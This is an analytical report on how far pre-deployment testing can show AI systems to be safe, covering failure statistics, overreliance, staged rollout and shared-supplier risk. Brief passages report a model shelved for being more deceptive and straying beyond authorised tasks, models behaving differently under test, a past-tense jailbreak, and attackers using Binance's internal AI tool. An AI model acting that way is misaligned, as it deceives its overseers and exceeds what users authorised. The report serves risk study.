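Participants in the labelling and training-data experiments were mostly members of the public. They judged articles, pictures or hypothetical decisions, with no shift to run or instruments to consult. Grid operators might use the same information better because they understand the physical system, or they might ignore it because they are responding to an alarm.

The forecast trained on mild winters would make a suitable test. Researchers could randomly assign crews on a simulator to receive one of four kinds of information:

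- a general notice that AI can make mistakes;
- a training summary that includes the temperature range;
- the forecast's error rates at different temperatures;
- an alert that appears only when the night is colder than any in the tests.

Each crew would work through mild and cold evenings in random order. On most cold evenings the forecast would be too low, but on some it would be right, perhaps because a factory closure offset the extra heating. Crews that always override the forecast after an alert would get those evenings wrong. On a few mild evenings, a faulty sensor would make the forecast wrong. If crews with the alert missed more of these errors than the other crews, they would be treating the absence of an alert as a guarantee that the forecast was right, much as people did with unlabelled pictures.

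The main results would be the share of wrong forecasts that crews override and the share of right forecasts that they override. At the error rates given at the start of this section, overriding 70 per cent of wrong forecasts instead of 50 per cent would prevent 1.4 errors per 100 decisions. An increase of about five percentage points in the share of right forecasts overridden would cancel that gain.

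The trial would need about 93 wrong forecasts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. It would need about 590 right forecasts in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 5 per cent in how often crews override right forecasts. The real numbers would be higher, because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar.

The trial could test labels at the same time. Half the crews would receive a chatbot's evening briefing that repeats the forecast and carries an "AI-generated" label, and the other half would get the same briefing without the label. Researchers would count how often each half checked a source that did not depend on the forecast, such as live demand or records from an older, colder winter. They should repeat the trial after six months of normal use, because by then crews may dismiss an alert that appears every cold night,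 as operators did with the Therac-25's error messages.

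## Whether harmful side effects can be found before deployment

Some harms appear only after people have worked with an AI system for months, and most tests finish long before then. For example, a crew that takes an alert seriously on the first cold night may ignore it by the end of the winter. Anyone who wants to rely on tested AI needs to know which harms a test can find in advance.

### From a broken vase to a weakened institution

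AI researchers use the term "side effects" for harmful consequences that a system's objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward covers only the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might instead short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage.

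The fault lies in this robot's objective, which covers one aspect of the room and ignores the rest, and not in any broken part. An AI that minimises a grid's fuel costs would likewise ignore wear on the gas plants unless an engineer had thought to include it. Amodei and colleagues saw more danger in systems that control things directly, such as industrial processes, than in systems that only make recommendations, because people may be unable to correct the harm.

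"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising an AI for every change it makes, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm. A robot that suddenly stops may drop a heavy box, and an AI that suddenly stops balancing a grid may cause a blackout. The paper also considers penalising influence, but finds that an existing measure would not work unmodified because it reflects how precisely an AI can control events. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes scores at most one bit, no more than a light switch.

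Researchers have since built simulated tests for side effects. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which an AI must move from one place to another without changing its surroundings in ways it cannot undo. Such a test works because its programmers already know what the AI could damage.

The idea of side effects also applies to institutions. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Hendrycks and colleagues widened the scope of AI safety in 2022 to include monitoring and systemic effects. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between what evaluators can measure in a system with no assigned use and what they can measure only among people and in society, such as effects on trust, autonomy and the concentration of authority. In a control room, harmful side effects would include the loss of the crew's manual skills and of its habit of checking the frequency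 meter.

An AI can erode a grid crew's skills by doing its job well, unlike a robot that breaks a vase through a clumsy action. A penalty for disturbing the grid would not prevent this, because the quantities that describe the grid don't include the crew's skills.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

Even when testers know which harm to look for, a rare one takes an enormous number of trials to rule out. The rule of thumb given earlier for widening an AI's authority, 3 ÷ number of trials, comes from a short calculation. Suppose an AI makes a harmful decision with probability p, independently each time. The chance of seeing none in n trials is:

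(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest plausible value of p, set this chance to 5 per cent and take natural logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The table applies the rule to the control room where an AI makes 300 recommendations a shift, or 900 a day.

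| Claim to establish | Trials needed, with no harmful decision | Time in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 harmful decision in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 3 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 5 weeks |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 11 months |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million | about 9 years |

A large payment network might collect three million decisions in a day, but someone still has to determine which of them were harmful. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person.

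The test is also hard to pass, even for an AI that is safe enough. An AI that makes one harmful decision in two million, half the rate the last target allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through three million trials without one. If one occurs, the highest plausible rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the testers need about 4.7 million trials in all to meet the target. The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule can suggest frequencies well above the true ones.

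The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose a utility tests a forecast on 3,000 nights, only five of them colder than −10°C, and finds no serious error. The results suggest an overall error rate below 1 in 1,000, but an error rate of up to 45 per cent on nights that cold is still plausible.

Medical researchers have long had to interpret trials in which nobody reported harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness can go into the formula as s, the share of harmful outcomes that the test would detect:

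highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

A test that detects half the cases of a harm needs twice as many trials as one that detects them all. If nobody measures a particular harm, no number of trials can put a limit on how often it occurs. For example, a test of forecasting accuracy does not detect deskilling.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers often set reliability targets for continuously running equipment in failures per hour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years.

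In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails once in ten billion hours on average, so engineers testing a single copy could expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they could still expect to wait 114 years.

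Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They applied it to six programs from an earlier experiment and estimated that, if the trend continued, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that no one can confirm such extreme reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

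These papers are about conventional software, and most uses of AI in a utility do not need a target designed for aircraft. But even a utility that would accept one AI-caused blackout in a century would need a record of 300 years of operation without one. Thirty similar utilities could collect that record in ten years, but they would have to deploy the AI first, and a fault in it could affect all thirty.

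Systems that receive inputs less often take less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, testing a system that receives one input a day could reach their target in about 1.3 years. A system that forecasts the next day's demand is one example. They considered such figures optimistic, partly because testers must also check whether each answer was right. For a demand forecast, the right answer exists only for past days. Thirty years of records without a serious error would show only that such errors happen less than about once in ten years.

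Engineers can reduce the number of trials needed by splitting the safety target between the AI and a separate safety layer. Suppose a grid can tolerate one dangerous instruction in ten million. Testing the AI alone would take 30 million trials without a dangerous instruction. But if the AI issues a dangerous instruction less than once in 10,000 times, and the safety layer misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those, the two together meet the target. Engineers could check the AI with about 30,000 trials and the layer with about 3,000 dangerous instructions.

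This saving depends on the AI and the layer failing independently. If the frost that misleads the AI also disables the layer's sensor, both will fail on the same night. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to systems that combine separately written programs, because at such low failure rates no practical experiment can establish that the programs fail independently. The division is still worthwhile because it catches many errors, but the figure of one in ten million rests on engineering judgement rather than measurement.

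### What a longer test would miss

Extra trials help only with the conditions that the test covers. Let u be the share of real cases that are unlike anything in the test, and assume the worst about them:

highest plausible failure rate in use ≈ 3 ÷ n + u

If three million trials show no harmful side effects but one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the highest plausible rate of harmful side effects is about 1 in 1,000. Running 30 million trials would barely lower that rate. The utility would learn far more from a few hundred trials in the unfamiliar conditions.

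After deployment, u tends to grow as households install heat pumps, a factory opens, or a cable to a neighbouring country changes where power flows. A supplier may also replace the model, which strictly speaking returns n to zero. The utility can repeat its tests if the supplier announces the change, but its operators also have to relearn when to doubt the output. *The Black Box Problem* (2025), an overview of AI in critical infrastructure, describes "update opacity", the difficulty of understanding why a model behaves differently after an update.

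Wide adoption also changes the conditions a system was tested under. A bank can test a trading model on past prices, but those prices come from a market in which other banks were not using the same model. If many banks adopt similar models, the models may all sell at once.

Attackers pose a special difficulty because they search for cases the test left out. If an AI mishandles one in a million requests from honest users, most of them will never notice, but an attacker who discovers such a request can send it every time.

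### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves began taking about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejects the accusation. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) traces the preparations to June, when an engineer downloaded a software tool that the attackers had altered. Binance replaced the engineer's device and credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency.

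In September a second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a fictitious company. Binance's security software did not detect the code, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. They started the theft from one of those computers nine days later.

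Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the new element in the hack. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, he thinks the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, did not require language models.

The theft illustrates how misleading an ordinary test can be. To find out whether an internal tool is useful, testers give it typical requests from honest engineers. A tool could handle them all correctly and still do great harm when a thief controls an engineer's computer. The theft does not prove that Binance tested its AI tool badly, and the attackers might have reached the wallets without the tool.

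A red team, a group that deliberately looks for ways to misuse a system, could have tried this attack in advance by starting from a compromised laptop, but only if it had thought of the attack first. Strict limits on what the tool could access would have depended less on foresight. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026).

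### Overreliance appears after deployment

Overreliance is a side effect of using AI. For example, a forecasting AI can make a utility's operators less watchful, which the utility does not intend and accuracy scores do not measure. Engineers cannot detect overreliance by testing the AI alone, because nobody is relying on it during the test.

Adding operators to the test helps only a little if the test is short. Suppose each crew works ten shifts in a two-week trial and sees about 3,000 recommendations, of which one in 1,000 is wrong. Each crew will see about three errors, too few to show whether it was catching fewer at the end than at the start. A more accurate AI makes this harder to detect, because long runs of correct recommendations make operators complacent and researchers have fewer errors to count.

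In the earlier example of human review, the overall error rate was 1.0 per cent when crews caught half of the AI's errors and 1.24 per cent when they caught a fifth. A utility that tested new crews would record the 1.0 per cent rate. If the crews' attention faded over two years, the rate would rise to 1.24 per cent even though the AI had not changed. Similarly, researchers in the Polish colonoscopy study could look for a decline in doctors' unaided work only after the doctors had begun using AI.

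A utility could run a two-year trial on simulators before adopting an AI. By the end, the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times. The trial might still be useful, because a crew's habits probably depend more on how reliable an AI seems than on which version it is. If so, utilities could share one long study instead of repeating it for every update. No one has yet shown that results about vigilance carry over from one version to the next.

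### The gap between tests and real use

General-purpose AI is harder to test than a forecast because people use it for so many tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice.

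One cause is that many tests do not measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model may find the right answer through a shortcut that would not work on a real problem.

Models with good test scores can also have problems that matter to users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warmer. The adjustment made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or confirming a false belief, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the unadjusted models. In another study, covering more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

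The remaining reason testing can miss harmful side effects is the variety of real use. Researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around a model's safety training, and a tester who had not thought of that would have missed it. Red teams can adapt to the model they are testing, but Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no problems does not mean the risk is low, especially when the team has limited time or access. AI models may also behave differently in tests than in real use.

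Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence from before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models do not remove the evaluation gap, because most of its causes lie in the tests and the variety of users. Governments increasingly accept that the gap exists, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The gap should be narrower for an AI with one fixed task, such as predicting demand from weather data. A chatbot that helps operators diagnose faults is more like the systems Bengio and colleagues describe.

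### What tests can establish

Testing is still useful because it can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

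OpenAI judged its own product by its own standards, but it had a commercial reason to release the model on time, so its decision is good evidence that the tests found something serious. Bengio and colleagues report that tests also led several developers to add safeguards to new models in 2025, because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

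Finding a fault takes far less work than showing that no fault exists. The chance that n trials reveal a problem at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Running 300 trials has a 95 per cent chance of catching a model that exceeds its authority in one task out of 100, but only a 0.03 per cent chance if it does so in one task out of a million. A failed test can therefore justify stopping a release, but a pass supports only a limited claim about the conditions and harms tested.

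| Question | What assessment before deployment can establish | What remains unknown until people use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the AI wrong? | Error rates in the conditions tested | Errors in conditions that nobody thought to test |
| Can attackers misuse it? | Whether known attacks work | Attacks that someone invents later |
| Do operators catch its errors? | Catch rates of crews new to the AI | Catch rates after months of success |
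| Can staff work without it? | How well they work without it today | Whether they get worse |
| What if many institutions adopt it? | How copies of it interact in a simulation | How real institutions react to each other |

A utility should collect the starting figures in the third and fourth rows before it switches the AI on, because it cannot measure them afterwards and needs them to tell how much its crews have changed.

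### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for evidence from real use has a drawback that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads.

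A utility that adopts an AI faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In the first month it can remove the AI in an afternoon, but it has no evidence that its crews are losing skills. After five years its drills may show that crews take 40 minutes to regain control instead of 12, but by then its staffing and procedures will depend on the AI.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, said many people take the pragmatic view that regulation needs a first catastrophe. Another interviewee, Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, objected that software developers are used to trying something, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. He feared that with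 AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right".

The Collingridge dilemma is less severe for overreliance than for an unexpected harm. In 1983, Bainbridge described how automation erodes operators' skills, so utilities already know what to look for, though not how fast it will happen in their own control rooms. They can also partly control how hard it will be to change course. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and arrangements that people can correct easily, because better forecasting would never be enough. Utilities still have to work out how to learn from real use before the AI becomes hard to remove.

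### Staged rollout and simulation

Giving the AI a small share of the work first can limit the harm it does before anyone notices a problem. Suppose the payment company's new AI makes one seriously harmful decision in 1,000, and the company discovers each one a month later, when a customer complains. If the AI handles all 1,000 suspicious transactions a day, it will make about 30 harmful decisions during that month, compared with about three if it handles a tenth of them.

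The smaller rollout also produces evidence more slowly. At 100 transactions a day, it takes 30 days to reach the 3,000 needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harmful decision, and the first complaint takes another month. A company that expanded the rollout after two weeks without complaints would have learned almost nothing. Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to happen and for someone to notice it, which for a forecast means including a cold winter.

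A staged rollout can also show whether using the AI affects how well people work without it. If a company with 12 control rooms chooses at random which ones get the AI first, it can compare their crews' performance in manual drills with that of crews still waiting for it. This would provide the randomised comparison that the Polish researchers lacked. The comparison would not reveal harms that arise only when nearly everyone uses the AI, because few people would be using it at that stage.

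Simulation is useful for testing conditions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Engineers can combine a night at −12°C with a failed sensor and a lost power line, and repeat it thousands of times with small variations. A simulator running ten decisions a second can complete three million in about three and a half days, compared with nine years in the control room. But speed alone does not reduce the term u in the earlier formula. If the simulator's programmers left out backup heaters, the AI could pass every simulated cold night and fail on the first real one. Utilities can reduce this problem by turning each near miss into a new simulated case. Crews also know that a simulator cannot cause a blackout, so they may be more or less attentive in it than at work.

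### Monitoring and rollback

Drug regulators do not expect trials to find every rare side effect, so they continue to collect reports after a medicine goes on sale. Doing the same for AI would mean recording its errors, the conditions in which it operates and how its users behave. For a control room, useful measures include the share of planted errors that crews catch, the time they take to regain control in drills, and the number of nights when conditions fall outside the range tested.

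Monitoring takes longer to reveal rare problems than frequent ones. If the payment company's AI went from 10 errors a day to 20, staff could notice within days, provided they checked whether its decisions were correct. If the chance of a system-wide failure rose from one day in 1,000 to one in 200, the company would need about 600 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Nor could it get a reliable failure rate from volunteered reports. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to classify how common a drug's side effects are.

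Managers should decide in advance which results will make them act, such as a crew taking longer to regain control than the grid's reserve would last. Without such a threshold, they can easily accept each small decline, especially when the AI is saving money every day.

Acting may mean rolling back to an earlier version of the AI or to the method it replaced. This works well for a bad software update if the utility has kept the old version and rehearsed the switch. A utility that depends on a supplier's online service may have no old version to keep. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing problems after deployment disrupts operations and that current measures have limited effect. They add that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker with a copy can keep using it even after a utility stops using its own.

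Some harm happens too fast for a rollback to prevent it. At Binance, the thieves moved more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. They were still taking other funds nearly four hours after the first theft, while the exchange tried to lock down its systems. Restoring an earlier version of the AI tool that evening would not have recovered the stolen money.

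Deskilling happens too slowly for rollback to be a reliable remedy. A utility can reinstall last year's model in an hour, but that does not restore its crews' skills. To keep rollback possible, the utility would have to start regular shifts without the AI in the first month, when they still seem unnecessary.

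## Whether shared dependence on the same AI makes failures spread

Regular shifts without AI keep one utility's crews in practice, but neighbouring utilities may depend on the same AI. If it fails, all of them may need their fallbacks at the same time, when none has spare power to lend. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component, model, supplier or data source.

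Failures can spread among users of AI in at least three ways:

- Shared error: many organisations use the same model, so it makes the same mistake in all of them. Twenty utilities might buy a demand forecast trained on mild winters and all be short of power on the first severe night.
- Supplier outage: a cloud company or model developer stops working, and every customer loses the service at once.
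- Amplification: separate systems react alike to one signal and make it stronger. If trading programs at several banks sell because a price is falling, their sales push it down further.

A second supplier can protect a bank from an outage, but programs from different suppliers can still amplify a market fall by selling at the same moment.

### The mathematics of common-cause failure

Suppose a payment company has two safeguards against faulty instructions, and each fails once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million times (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). To allow for shared causes, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which the nuclear industry developed in the 1970s. Let p be the chance that one safeguard fails, and β the share of its failures whose cause also disables the other:

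chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If β is 10 per cent, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that, so the safeguards fail together about once in 10,000 times. That is roughly a hundred times as often as the company expected.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards fail together | Three safeguards fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
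| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The last column assumes that a shared cause disables all three safeguards. At a β of 10 per cent, a third safeguard adds almost no protection. The company would gain far more by giving its two existing safeguards different data, sensors and suppliers, because cutting β to 1 per cent would make joint failures about nine times rarer.

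This also affects the earlier example, in which an AI and a safety layer together let through one dangerous instruction for every ten million instructions issued. If 1 per cent of the AI's dangerous instructions have a cause that also disables the layer, the rate rises to about one in 910,000.

Sharing an AI changes the timing of failures as well as their number. Suppose 20 banks each lose their payment service on one day in 1,000. Whether they share one AI or each run their own, they lose a total of 20 days of service over 1,000 days, on average. Separate systems nearly always fail one at a time, so customers can pay with another bank's card, but when a shared system fails, all 20 banks lose service on the same day. A bank cannot see this difference in its own records, and its break-even calculation leaves out the harm to customers who have no other bank to use.

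A shared supplier may still be the better choice if it is more reliable than anything the banks could build. If it fails on only one day in 10,000, the banks lose a total of two days of service instead of 20. Sharing is then worse only if losing all 20 banks at once does more than ten times as much harm as losing the 20 banks one at a time.

### One model with many users

Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues found that it missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent) at the University of Michigan's hospital. Other hospitals may have had the same problem without knowing it. But patients develop sepsis at different times, so the errors did not overwhelm many hospitals at once. A shared error becomes a joint failure when something triggers it everywhere at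 the same time, as a cold front would if it caused the same error in twenty demand forecasts.

Normally, a grid benefits when its utilities' forecasts go wrong in different ways, because one that is too high offsets one that is too low. If s is the typical error of one utility, n the number of utilities and r the correlation between any two utilities' errors, then:

typical total error = s × √[n + n(n − 1)r]

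With 20 utilities and a typical error of 30 megawatts each, the total is about 134 megawatts if the errors are unrelated (r = 0), 435 if r is 0.5, and 600 if all the utilities make the same error (r = 1). A grid with 200 megawatts of reserve could cover only the first of these. (The figures are invented.)

Buying from different developers lowers r only if their models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance when there are three wrong options. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Danielsson and Uthemann's advice to consult several AI vendors is still sensible, but three vendors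 may provide much less than three independent opinions. These results come from test questions, and the correlation could be higher or lower in fraud detection or load forecasting.

### The 2026 survey of British finance

The best figures on shared suppliers come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent used AI. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that answered in full and, as Legal 500 points out, describe only those firms, not the whole sector.

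Among those 105, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46 per cent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had given any agent broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent used or planned to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

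Firms have been less cautious about depending on suppliers. Third parties provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported and 53 per cent of those that mattered most to the business. The top three providers accounted for 79 per cent of reported relationships in cloud and computing, and 54 per cent in AI models. Firms described many cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, yet Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested exit plans. Firms also knew less about the systems they bought. For systems built in-house, 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24 per cent for systems from third parties.

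The 79 per cent is a share of relationships, so it does not mean that 79 per cent of firms would stop working if one company failed. A bank with two cloud suppliers has two relationships, and a marketing chatbot may count as much as a payment system. The survey also cannot show how many firms use the same model for the same task, which a regulator would need to know to assess shared errors. A few users seem to matter a great deal, since the ten respondents with the most AI had 62 per cent of all the high-importance systems.

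The 2024 figures below look worse than those from two years earlier. They come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI from third parties | a third of use cases | 39% of systems |
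| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |

Some of this increase may come from differences between the surveys. The earlier survey counted uses of AI and the later one counted systems, and one system can have several uses. The mix of firms also changed. If 90 per cent of banks and 60 per cent of other firms used AI, increasing banks' share of the sample from 50 to 87 per cent would raise the share of surveyed firms using AI from 75 to 86 per cent without any firm changing its behaviour. Growing dependence on a few suppliers is plausible, but measuring how fast it is growing would require surveying the same firms repeatedly.

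### When a supplier fails

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they used every day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. The crashes happened because the update contained data that CrowdStrike's conventional software could not handle, not because an AI failed. But they show how a product that thousands of organisations had installed as a safeguard could itself become the common cause of their failures.

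AI suppliers could cause a similar failure. In February, members of the Bank of England's AI consortium said that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that firms have limited control over this, which they saw as a possible source of correlated risk. Firms might recover more easily than CrowdStrike's customers did, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can restore the old version for everyone at once. But the failure might be harder to notice than a crashed computer. An update that made a fraud model slightly worse could affect many banks for weeks before anyone detected it.

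The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is a closer example, since every customer lost them on the same evening. But the models were too new for their withdrawal to show what would happen if customers lost an established service.

British regulators can gain direct oversight of a supplier once the Treasury designates it a "critical third party", one whose failure could threaten the financial system. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", and the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby expected to make the first decisions during 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI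 risks*.

Designation would let regulators examine a supplier's resilience, but banks would still need a way to work during an outage. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022. She also raised the possibility of requiring key firms to keep completely separate backup systems. Both measures would lower β but would be expensive, and she presented both as open questions.

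### The flash crash of 2010

Disruptions can grow without a faulty product or an outage. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. In a joint report that September, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced much of the fall to one automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

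The selling program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. An automatic halt then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover.

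The flash crash was not an AI failure either, since the program that sold the contracts followed a simple rule chosen by a person. The program's role is also disputed, partly because prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to the fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016. But the regulators' account shows how programs can each do what their owners intended and together cause a crash.

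A small formula shows why the number of similar programs matters. Suppose every fall in price triggers enough selling to cause a further fall g times as large, which triggers another, and so on. If g is less than 1:

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − g)

If ten funds follow the same strategy and each adds 0.05 to g, then g is 0.5 and an initial fall of 1 per cent becomes 2 per cent. If eight more funds adopt the strategy, g rises to 0.9 and the same initial fall becomes 10 per cent. If g reaches 1 or more, prices keep falling until something interrupts the selling. In real markets, bargain hunters usually reduce g by buying as prices drop, but they may hold back if they cannot tell why the price is moving.

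Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous systems could make deposits and investments move faster, even if each system pursued its intended objective. The committee thought that AI agents still had limited use in the most important financial functions.

### Experiments with AI traders

In her April letter, Breeden told MPs that the Bank was working with foreign partners on simulations of AI trading agents to find out when such agents herd, or act alike in a way that could make a crisis worse. The work became public in June as Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. LLM agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. Researchers will compare them with agents that follow simple rules, look for the causes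 of correlated behaviour, and test how far it amplifies stress, according to the BIS's *Project Logos*. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, and no results had been published by late November.

A US Federal Reserve study has produced more reassuring results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had LLMs repeat an experiment with finance professionals that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. Hansen and Lee used 32 AI agents and averaged the answers of four language models for each. Each trader has a private but unreliable clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and following the others.

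Whether herding makes sense depends on the price. Suppose an asset is worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances at the start, and each trader has a clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. One trader buys, and the price rises from 50 to 70. The next trader has a bad clue, which cancels the first trader's good one, so the asset is worth 50 on average and the second trader should sell at 70. But if two traders had bought and the price were still 50, the asset would be worth 70 on average even to a third trader with a bad clue, who could expect to profit by following the crowd.

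In a draft from July 2025, Hansen and Lee wrote that AI agents herded less than the human participants. They revised this slightly in the version published in September, writing that the agents made more rational decisions than people and relied mostly on their private clues. Such agents might therefore produce fewer price bubbles if they were widely used. But Hansen and Lee could also get the agents to herd, where herding was profitable, by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. This matters because a trading firm would probably give its agents the same instruction.

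The contrast with people is also less dramatic than it sounds, because Cipriani and Guarino's professionals seldom herded when the price took earlier trades into account, and they often chose not to trade at all. More importantly, the experiment gave each trader a separate clue. If 30 funds ask the same model to interpret the same news, they may all sell without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee's result is good evidence against panic about other traders as a cause of correlated trading, but it does not test whether sharing a model causes it. Averaging four models for each agent also hides any mistakes that only one model makes.

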